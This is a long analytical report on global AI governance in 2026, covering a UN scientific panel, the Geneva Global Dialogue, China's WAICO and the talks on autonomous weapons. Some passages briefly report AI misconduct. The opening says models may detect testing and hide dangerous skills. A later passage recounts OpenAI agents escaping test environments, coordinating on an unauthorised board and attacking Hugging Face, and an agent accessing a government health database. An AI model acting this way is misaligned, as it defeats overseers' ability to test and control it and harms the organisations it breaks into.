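Testing does not solve this, they add, because some models can detect when they are being tested and could hide a dangerous skill until after release. Researchers are working on ways to look inside models, for example by training a second program to judge from a model's internal activity whether it is being honest. But outsiders can use such methods on a closed model only if the developer gives them deep access. Developers mostly design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts see mainly the results that companies choose to share.

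The panel's findings on human oversight affect nearly every international text on AI ethics. The OECD, UNESCO and the Council of Europe all ask for such oversight, but according to the panel nobody has yet turned it into a measurable requirement. Adding a human reviewer also doesn't automatically improve results. If the bank made one employee approve all 200 of the model's daily refusals, she would have 2.4 minutes for each in an eight-hour day and would probably approve nearly all of them. The experts would rather have people concentrate on uncertain cases and those that need context or ethical judgement. If the bank sent her only the 20 most doubtful refusals, she would have 24 minutes for each, but a rule that only requires "human oversight" would allow either arrangement.

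The panel also listed more than 40 types of governance instruments, from binding laws to company codes, and found that they rarely include a way to measure whether they work. Some include no measures at all, while others count only inputs such as money or training courses. The experts warn that governance could become "symbolic". UNESCO's count of countries it has helped likewise doesn't show whether the help worked.

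The report summarises existing research, and for several key points on alignment and control it cites the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio also chairs, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. The panel's contribution is mostly political. Scientists from the United States, China, Russia and Iran put their names to these findings, although the report represents "broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every sentence. This will make it harder for governments to dismiss the warnings as Western or commercially motivated.

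The report comes close to a recommendation in one place, where the experts call for more sustained talks between AI developers, states and scientists and describe a UN-based platform as "one promising option". This conclusion is convenient for a UN panel but reasonable, since the experts describe the existing venues as partial and ad hoc.

The panel's first full report is due in 2027, but it can respond to events sooner through its briefs. In September 2026 it published a brief on the attack on Hugging Face. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) summarises the brief. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their testing environments and coordinated through an unauthorised message board. The panel gave governments this account about two months after the attack, which is quick by UN standards.

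### Geneva and the missing common ground

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. In *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on *EJIL: Talk!*, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, international lawyers analysed the national statements for "anchors", shared views of the problem on which a discussion could build.

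States did not agree on human rights as a common standard for AI. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly wanted AI grounded in human rights law. The statements by Türkiye, Japan, the Group of 77 and China, and a group of states that promotes AI capacity-building did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The lawyers conclude that the need for a global approach based on human rights "divides jurisdictions".

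This reading describes priorities fairly, but it probably overstates the disagreement. Japan and Türkiye were among the 55 original sponsors of the 2024 American resolution, which included a clause against systems that violate human rights. Japan has also signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty, while Australia, which did mention human rights in Geneva, has not. A short speech covers what a government most wanted to talk about that day. The Group of 77's silence is stronger evidence of disagreement, because its statement was negotiated on behalf of well over 100 countries, but it does not prove opposition.

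Participants did not firmly agree on basic principles of governance either. Many called for some coordination of rules, but lawyers who reviewed the statements found very little in them about which forum should prevent AI from becoming a danger to peace or security.

The recurring theme was access to AI technology and countries' ability to set conditions for that access. The lawyers think this theme fits the UN's work on development and could lead to real commitments. It also fits the unequal distribution of AI computing power. According to the panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%, leaving 10% for everyone else.

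Access to AI is connected to alignment and ethics, though distinct from them. Suppose a small country's banks buy their lending software abroad. If the government can only accept or refuse the software, accepting it means accepting any faulty goal or bias built into it. A regulator with the staff and computing power to test the software on local loans can make access depend on the result. The panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Capacity-building is usually associated with growth, but it could therefore also improve safety if some of the money goes to regulators. If it all goes to data centres and apps, more people will depend on systems that their governments cannot check.

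The Co-Chairs, ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The protection of children stood out among its recurring themes, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). States can agree on this ethical standard without first settling their differences over human rights in general.

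### The vote on Russia's draft

In late November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, considered a Russian draft on AI. The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian uses of AI in development, and it addresses support for the panel and the Dialogue. Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, Dmitry Chumakov, presented it as opposing monopolies. In remarks carried by the Russian broadcaster Vesti, he argued that AI should not belong to selected states or companies and that developing countries should get wider access to it.

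The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to the UN figures in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). (The Russian online newspaper Vek gives 42 abstentions, but the UN's figure is more likely to be right because it brings the total to 183 states, as many as voted on another draft in the same batch.) Abstentions do not count towards the result, so the draft passed with 58% of the votes counted, but with the support of only 41% of the UN's members.

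Governments gave quite different reasons:

| Country or group | Vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | The draft favoured particular technologies and approaches |
| Ireland, for the EU | Against | It departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence another UN digital process before states had discussed the substance |
| United Kingdom | Against | The text did not have consensus |
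| Canada, also for Australia and New Zealand | Against | Mainly procedural objections |
| Mexico | For | But states should respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue |
| Zambia | Abstained | No secured money for poorer countries to take part properly in the second Dialogue |

Hardly any of this concerns how AI systems should behave. The EU's "other process" is probably the review of the Global Digital Compact, which starts in the Assembly's 2027–28 session. Russia replied that its draft created no duplicate processes. Britain's reason is somewhat circular, since its own vote contributed to the lack of consensus, but it makes sense as a defence of the Assembly's practice of adopting AI texts without a vote.

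Zambia's complaint may be the most useful one. Resolution 79/325 relies on voluntary donations to fund travel for delegates from developing countries. Without those donations, the governments the Dialogue is supposed to benefit will have trouble attending it. Zambia had sponsored the American resolution in 2024, so it probably did not abstain out of a general dislike of UN work on AI.

A wider breakdown of consensus in the committee may explain why the AI draft went to a vote, but it explains the result much less well. The committee approved 13 texts, and 12 of them needed a recorded vote, including one on sand and dust storms that the United States opposed because it mentioned meetings in Tehran. Three states opposed that draft, while 57 opposed the AI draft.

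Russia's sponsorship probably mattered as well. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, presented the draft as a challenge to the West, which gave Western governments little reason to support it. Many of the 57 opponents support both the panel and the Dialogue, and the EU had warmly welcomed their creation, so opposing the draft did not necessarily mean opposing UN discussion of AI.

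Drafts approved by the Second Committee still have to go to the full Assembly, usually in December. The same 193 states have seats in both, so a very different result there would be surprising.

### What the United States objects to

American policy has changed a great deal since 2024. When the US ambassador introduced the first resolution, she told the Assembly that the world must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. Secretary-General António Guterres has since used almost the same words to promote the Dialogue, but the US government no longer agrees with that view.

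The clearest recent statement of the US position came on 23 September 2026, when the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation, a research institute at New York University. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

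The United States accepts some international cooperation on AI. It endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in the same month that it voted against the panel's members, and it sent an official to the Dialogue in Geneva. The Center on International Cooperation reports a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. Washington evidently prefers voluntary texts and small groups to a UN process in which it has one vote in 193.

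The charge of overreach is weak if taken literally, because the panel may not prescribe policy and the Dialogue can adopt nothing that binds a state or a company. The worry about drift toward binding rules is more serious. Governments have to look for "common understandings" in 2027, and these will feed into the review of the Compact. Non-binding texts sometimes become law, as the OECD's definition of an AI system did in the EU. A government that wants no global rules on AI therefore has some reason to object before other states treat such understandings as settled.

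But if the United States objects and stays away from the consultations, other governments will write the common understandings without it. Its absence would also hurt everyone else, because the United States has three-quarters of the largest clusters' computing power, and an agreement without it would not cover most of the companies that build frontier AI.

### For and against a forum that only talks

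The best argument for the Dialogue is that most countries have no other major forum for discussing AI governance. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions on the subject. The G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe choose their members, and the hosts of the AI summits choose whom to invite. At the UN, every government can attend on formally equal terms. Interest has also grown quickly. In the Assembly's general debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 speakers raised AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

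Talking can also help states agree on rules later. After an accident, states that have heard the same scientific findings and know what the others fear can negotiate faster than states starting from nothing. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first assessment in 1990, and governments adopted a framework convention two years later. Emissions still kept rising for decades, so the precedent is much less encouraging about the results of treaties than about the chances of reaching them.

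The first objection is to the format. If each of 170 states speaks for only five minutes, the speeches take 14 hours, roughly the length of a two-day meeting. The lawyers who analysed the Geneva statements note that dialogues "are not concurrent monologues". The Center on International Cooperation, which broadly supports the process, says that the participation of every country gives it legitimacy but is also the source of its main weakness, because it makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator.

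Governments can also use the talks as an excuse for delay. A government that wants to avoid a rule on AI agents can say that the matter is before the Dialogue and wait a year, while developers release several new generations of models. The Dialogue excludes military AI, including some of the uses where losing control would be most dangerous.

On balance the forum seems worth having, mainly because it costs little and the panel's reports give poorer countries technical advice they could not easily get elsewhere. No rival set of binding global rules is close to adoption, which weakens the argument that the forum delays better rules. The Dialogue is harder to defend as a way of making AI systems safer in the next few years. For that, the common understandings would have to include something specific, such as independent tests of AI agents before release, and the United States and China would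 both have to accept it.

The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Assembly can then decide, in its review of the Global Digital Compact, whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. The panel's 40 experts have terms until February 2029, but the resolution does not guarantee that the panel will last that long.

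## China's initiatives and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China has made its own proposals on AI governance since 2023, and they have become steadily more concrete. The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 is a set of principles, and the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 is a list of tasks. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is meant to be a permanent international body, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. As part of the same effort, China led the 2024 UN resolution on building countries' AI capacity.

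### The Initiative and the Action Plan

President Xi Jinping announced the Initiative two weeks before the Bletchley summit, at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of investment abroad. Much of it resembles the OECD principles. Under the Initiative, developers should make AI more explainable, protect personal data and avoid bias based on ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender, while governments should set up ethical reviews and risk-based testing of AI systems. On alignment in the narrow sense, it states bluntly that developers should ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

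The Initiative differs from the Western texts mainly on sovereignty and access. It says that anyone who supplies AI to another country should respect that country's sovereignty and obey its laws, and that nobody should use AI to interfere in its internal affairs. It also says that all countries, whatever their size or social system, have an equal right to develop and use AI. China opposes "exclusive groups" that hold others back and "unilateral coercive measures", meaning sanctions. The obvious target is the American restrictions on chip exports. Iran had earlier tried to get the phrase "unilateral coercive measures" into UNESCO's recommendation, but failed.

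Respect for sovereignty can conflict with a common ethical standard. Suppose a bank buys foreign lending software that gives lower scores to everyone in certain districts, where most people belong to one ethnic group. The software falls short of the Initiative's principle on bias. But if such scoring is legal in the bank's country, the government there could dismiss foreign criticism as interference. The Initiative also refers to the "rights and interests of humanity" where the OECD and UNESCO refer to human rights. It is hard to see how an applicant who was refused a loan could claim an interest of humanity for herself, as she could a human right.

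The Action Plan came out at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The English translation of Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) begins by calling AI a potential "international public good". Most of its 13 points are about spreading the technology through infrastructure, data, industrial uses and training for developing countries. The one point on safety calls on countries to assess risks promptly, manage systems according to their risk, build ways of testing them, share information about threats and fund research on making AI easier to interpret. The plan sets no threshold at which a developer would have to stop.

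### Two clauses on human control

The Initiative's clause on control has a counterpart in the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), whose Article 8 covers transparency and oversight.

| | China's Initiative | Council of Europe's convention |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | AI always remains under human control | "Adequate" requirements for transparency and oversight |
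| Who has to act | Developers | Governments that ratify |
| Exceptions | None in the clause | Requirements vary with context and risk |
| Legal force | None | Binding once the treaty is in force |

The Chinese clause is much stricter on paper than the convention. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face clearly did not meet it. Whether they met the convention's requirements would depend on what oversight the developer's government required and whether the research exemption applied. But a government that ratifies the convention must have some oversight rules and report on them, whereas the Initiative imposes no duties.

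The Initiative also does not define control, and a regulator would need a definition before testing for it. If one employee can switch off the servers running 1,000 agents, the company controls them in one sense, even if nobody has checked what they are doing.

### What the members of WAICO agreed to

China proposed the organisation in July 2025, on the day the Action Plan came out, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). States signed its founding agreement less than a year later. The Council of Europe's treaty took much longer, but it creates duties about AI rather than an organisation.

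*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". WAICO is not a UN agency, although Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. That is a change from 2023, when China supported discussions within the UN framework about an international institution for AI.

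Three days after the signing, China's official news agency Xinhua reported what the organisation would do first:

1. Help developing countries build AI capacity through training, technical cooperation and joint research.
2. Match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, encourage its use across industries and support open-source projects.
3. Support the UN's role, including by carrying out the Global Digital Compact.

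None of the three is about testing AI systems or keeping them under control, but safety is among the organisation's general objectives. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists these as wider cooperation, better access to AI, and "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" AI. (The RCC is a communications body of former Soviet states, six of which signed.) A member government that wanted joint safety tests could therefore argue that they fit the organisation's purpose, but it would have to persuade the others to make them a priority.

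The RCC also lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's main functions. This usually means getting countries to choose the same or compatible standards, which does not require a power to impose them. Xinhua's report suggests WAICO is unlikely to have such a power. It describes the organisation as a platform for exchange and cooperation, and says joining will not bring "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others. "Unnecessary" leaves some room for necessary constraints, but a government could reasonably sign on the understanding that nobody would force a standard on it.

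WAICO could still influence standards without binding anyone. If its members agreed on a common format for testing lending software and wrote it into their national laws, those laws would require banks to use it, much as the EU's AI Act made the OECD's definition of AI binding. The members might also simply promote existing standards, since China's Action Plan relies on ISO, the IEC and the International Telecommunication Union for standards work.

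According to Xinhua, the agreement covers the organisation's structure, decision-making and membership. But in August, SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reported that WAICO was still finalising its leadership and governance. Only the seat in Shanghai was certain. Chinese officials promise sovereign equality and joint consultation, which sounds closer to consensus than to majority voting. If so, common safety rules would be as hard to agree on in WAICO as in other consensus bodies.

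### Ratification so far

China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, in a one-sentence decision that Xinhua published. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first to ratify and would keep working to get the organisation running, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Russian government accepted the agreement on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. Neither government mentioned how many ratifications the agreement needs before it enters into force.

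WAICO has therefore reached "signed as law" on the six-stage scale, and at least two of its members have consented to be bound. That label slightly overstates the agreement's effect, because the agreement mainly obliges states to take part in an organisation. Even after it enters into force, a bank or an AI developer in a member country will have no new duty.

### Who joined and who stayed out

The 29 original signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The Asian signatories included Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran,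 Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November the Chinese government counted 38 founding members, so one more had joined.

The United States, Britain, Canada, France and Germany have not joined WAICO. India, Japan and South Korea do not appear among the members named in Chinese, Russian and news accounts, and China would very likely have named such important signatories. The absence of the United States matters most because it has three quarters of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, which leaves WAICO's members with at most a quarter.

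This matters more for alignment than for access to AI. China can train officials in Tanzania or lend computing power to researchers in Laos without American help, but it cannot use WAICO to keep American frontier AI under human control.

### What the United States and China have discussed

Any limit on frontier AI that covers both the United States and China will therefore have to come from elsewhere, probably direct talks. The two governments held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, Chinese officials complained about American restrictions, and the meeting ended without a joint statement. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi reached their agreement on nuclear weapons that November.

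No further formal round of talks on AI safety appears to have taken place in 2025. Donald Trump and Xi met in Busan that October, and China's account of the meeting listed AI among several promising areas for cooperation, along with fighting telecoms fraud and infectious diseases, but this committed neither side to anything.

The two countries made more progress in 2026, when Trump and Xi reportedly discussed guardrails and their governments reached their narrow deal on AI incidents. Such a deal could be useful if, for example, an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers without anyone intending it. Chinese officials might take the break-in for a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation from Washington could prevent retaliation. But the deal addresses failures only after they have happened, and it sets no shared limit on what developers may build.

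### The Qiushi essay

Official Chinese warnings about AI risk have become much stronger. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

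The first warning closely matches a joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists in Shanghai in July 2025. A year before the essay, a World Internet Conference report co-led by a Chinese researcher and a British-based researcher had already presented China's official AI texts as addressing "the risks of technological loss of control".

China is behind in computing power, and an interest in limiting the leader may be part of its motive. But that interest explains the essay poorly, since Qiushi is written mainly for party officials at home. A better reason for caution is that the essay is neither a law nor an offer to another government. The scientists wanted red lines that other countries could verify, and China has not made anything like that part of WAICO's first priorities. So far, China and the scientists agree much more about the danger than about the remedy.

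### Wider participation or a rival bloc

The Chinese government presents WAICO as a response to the wishes of the Global South, meant to close the gap in access to AI, according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese newspaper *Economic Daily*, argues that developing countries are badly under-represented in AI governance. An African technology confederation calls the organisation a significant opportunity for the continent to strengthen its AI capabilities, according to IT Edge News' *TICON Africa backs global AI cooperation body*.

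They have a point about the need, since researchers and developers in all of Africa have access to fewer than 1,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI, according to a UN envoy quoted in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). The company in the conditional treaty example, with 10,000 chips, would have more than ten times as many. At least 13 African states, about a quarter of the continent, have signed the agreement, so the offer evidently appeals to governments, though it is still unknown what they will receive.

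Mills, a journalist, instead calls WAICO "a rival governance bloc" that attracts poorer countries faster than the UN's institutions can reach them. The claim that it is faster than the UN is doubtful, since nearly 170 states took part in the UN's Dialogue in Geneva, nine days before 29 signed in Shanghai. The list of absentees and American policy are better evidence of a bloc. *Winning the Race* (2025), which the White House published three days before China's Action Plan, called for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies and exporting American AI to allies. Each government can therefore find reasons to see the other's cooperation as an attempt to win customers and votes.

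However, the members' other commitments suggest that WAICO is not a closed bloc. Brazil has adhered to the OECD's Recommendation and Georgia has signed the Council of Europe's treaty, and neither had to give up that commitment to join WAICO. China also still invites other countries to join. WAICO has not yet produced any rules, so for now it looks more like a club for obtaining technology than a rival system of rules.

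That could change if WAICO's standards diverged from others. A company selling lending software in both Brazil and the EU might then have to pass two incompatible tests for bias, and regulators could no longer rely on each other's results. Capacity-building could have the opposite effect if WAICO trained regulators to test imported software themselves, including software from China.

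## The talks on autonomous weapons

Since 2014, states have met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to discuss weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. Neither the Council of Europe's treaty nor the UN's Global Dialogue covers military AI. The CCW talks are the longest-running attempt to turn an ethical limit on AI into binding law. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, the convention's 128 parties agreed to work on an "instrument" on such weapons until 2028, but did not agree on whether it should be legally binding.

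### A convention built from protocols

The CCW is a framework convention from 1980. Its five protocols cover weapons with fragments undetectable by X-ray, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war.

Supporters of a sixth protocol often cite the one on blinding lasers as a precedent. Governments agreed on it in 1995, before armies had used such weapons, and it had 111 parties in May 2026, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The parties include the United States, Russia and China. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because a blinding laser is a single device that few armies badly wanted, whereas software can make almost any drone or missile autonomous.

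The convention's record since then is poor. It has produced no new law regulating weapons in the past 30 years, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). (The protocol on explosive remnants dates from 2003, but it is mainly about clearing them up.)

### What meaningful human control would require

Campaigners and many governments want people to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. No treaty defines the phrase. Roughly, it means that whoever launches a weapon knows what it will attack, where and when, well enough to answer for the result, and can still intervene if something changes.

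Suppose an army sends out a drone to attack any tank it finds within 20 square kilometres over the next six hours. The commander does not choose which tank it attacks or when. If a civilian vehicle enters each square kilometre once every ten hours on average, about 12 will appear during the mission (20 × 6 ÷ 10), and the commander cannot assess any of them at launch. If the army limits the same drone to one square kilometre and half an hour, the expected number falls to 0.05, and one person with a stop button could probably deal with the rare vehicle that does appear. Control therefore depends on how an army uses the weapon as well as how engineers built it.

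The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, argues in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know exactly who or what the weapons will hit. It wants states to ban those that behave unpredictably or target people, and to restrict the rest.

The two bans correspond fairly well to the two senses of alignment. If a drone has learned to recognise tanks by their hot engines and attacks a tractor, it has failed its designers, much as the bank's first loan model did. If it correctly finds and kills people who match a profile, it has done what its designers wanted, and the objection is the ethical one that no machine should select which person dies.

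### From the first meetings to the guiding principles

In 2013 the convention's parties asked their chairperson to call an informal meeting of experts. Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to every party and also works by consensus.

In 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles. The most important are that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Under the others, states should:

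- make sure that the way people and machines interact keeps the weapons' use lawful;
- keep the weapons within a responsible human chain of command;
- review the legality of new weapons;
- protect them against hacking and theft;
- assess risks during design and testing;
- consider whether the technology could help armies obey the law;
- avoid treating machines as if they were human;
- avoid hampering peaceful uses of the technology.

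The eleventh principle describes the CCW as an appropriate forum for discussing autonomous weapons. None of the eleven principles bans any weapon, which helps explain why Russia and the United States could both accept them.

The Japan Times (2021) reported that the United States, Japan and others blocked any move towards binding measures at the December 2021 Review Conference, a meeting the parties hold about every five years. Two years later the parties gave the experts a narrower task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature (United Nations, 2025). It was the group's first three-year mandate, according to the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

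### The experts' report of September 2026

The experts worked on a draft called the rolling text. The version in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) begins with the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A state could therefore accept a paragraph for months and still withdraw its agreement at the end. At the March 2026 session, Belgium warned the group against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to the peace organisation WILPF.

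The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. This description excludes weapons for which the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing. It therefore covers a drone that searches for tanks, but not one that steers itself towards a tank chosen by its operator.

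According to 日本時事新聞, the report calls on states to keep these weapons under responsible human command and to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the scale of an operation. Operators should be able to stop or disable the weapons where feasible. States should also guard against bias in data and models, and against "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's judgement. These recommendations are more useful than the 2019 principles, because an investigator could ask a commander what area and time limits applied. But the experts did not agree on any prohibitions. The ICRC complained that they had mostly confirmed general principles of existing law, and that a ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but did not appear in the final text.

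The 128 states shared a text in September but did not all interpret it the same way. World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised* reported that the agreement affirms the need for meaningful human control. In a transcript published by the United Nations, Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. Türkiye also said that the experts' work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

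### The votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly can vote on the same subject without consensus. Since 2023 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has approved a draft resolution on autonomous weapons every autumn:

| Year | Main request | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A UN report on governments' views | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | Consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 |
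| 2025 | Finish the elements "with a view to future negotiation" | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | Move on to negotiating an instrument | 163 | 5 | 9 |

Support stayed roughly constant as the requests became more demanding, so a large majority was evidently willing to say it wanted negotiations. Which states opposed them matters more. The United States was not among the three opponents in 2024, but in October 2026 it voted against, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. China abstained.

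Campaigners also tracked how many states were ready to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots (2025), an international campaign, reported a joint statement by 42 states in September 2025. The number had risen to over 70 by August 2026, including 66 parties to the CCW (Stop Killer Robots, 2026), and reached 98 during the Review Conference, according to the campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That title is slightly too strong, because JURIST describes the 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

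### The Review Conference of November 2026

Governments arrived in Geneva with very different plans. 日本時事新聞 compares three proposals with the eventual decision:

| | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
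| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on Monday 16 November, in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia objected to the participation of the EU and civil society groups, among others. The delegates continued informally to get around the veto, and they never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

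A clear majority still backed the plan for a protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes what happened to its wording:

1. By Thursday evening, square brackets, which mark disputed text, surrounded all the operative parts. Delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as a substitute for "protocol".
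2. On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. Nobody seemed to know what that was, since the CCW is already a framework for protocols.
3. During the night this became a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then one without that presumption.
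4. At about 2:00 on Saturday the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions.
5. By 3:30 the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors. His account of who objected to what is therefore less certain than the outcome, which few dispute. The adopted final document (CCW/CONF.VII/11) tasks the experts with writing an instrument by consensus without prejudging its nature, and does not contain the word "negotiate", according to 日本時事新聞.

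Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorized agreement to negotiations of any kind. The treaty's supporters made most of the concessions. A Brazilian diplomat said they were afraid of leaving with nothing, according to Politico, as cited in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### How much the new mandate is worth

Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" and noted that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC regretted that states had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" but saw the size of the majority as a strong signal. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement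 but acknowledged that it could also be viewed pessimistically. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin in 2026.

Switzerland has a point, because the experts had only been collecting elements since 2023 and now have to write the instrument itself, in two years instead of three. The change of verb may also matter less than one would expect from the late-night argument. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee's work led to a binding treaty in 2024.

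But that committee knew it was writing a treaty. The experts on weapons must first consider whether the laws of war need codifying or developing at all, and then recommend whether states should adopt the result as a binding protocol. Both their recommendation and the parties' decision to act on it require consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a protocol at either stage. Losing the word "protocol" and the prohibitions was therefore the real defeat for the treaty's supporters. The experts have 20 days of formal meetings to settle everything, starting on 1 March 2027.

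### Whether existing law is enough

Russia mainly argues that the laws of war already govern autonomous weapons. Its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, called it "premature" to develop restrictions or bans, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026). The United States argued in a paper of 4 November that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It preferred a non-binding text, which states could apply without waiting for ratifications and revise as technology changes. It also argued that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians.

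Parts of this argument are right. The law already forbids attacks that do not distinguish between civilians and fighters, so an army that released the tank-hunting drone over a busy town would probably break it. A more accurate weapon could also spare people whom a frightened soldier would shoot. And treaties are slow to change, as the Council of Europe's data protection convention has been.

The seven countries that led the push for a protocol, and most others, reply that the laws of war were not designed for automated decisions about targets. A commander has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain, which is hard to do six hours in advance for an area of 20 square kilometres. General rules also leave each government to decide, usually in secret, whether its own weapons are predictable enough, while a protocol could set a common test.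 The ban on weapons that target people would go beyond current law, which lets armies attack enemy fighters, so the claim that existing law is sufficient cannot settle whether to adopt the ban.

The parties have had a non-binding text since 2019, and the technology has spread in the seven years since. Another non-binding text would be quicker than a binding one, but it would repeat that approach. Activists say that armies have already used drones that can strike targets independently, but only in a few cases. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026.

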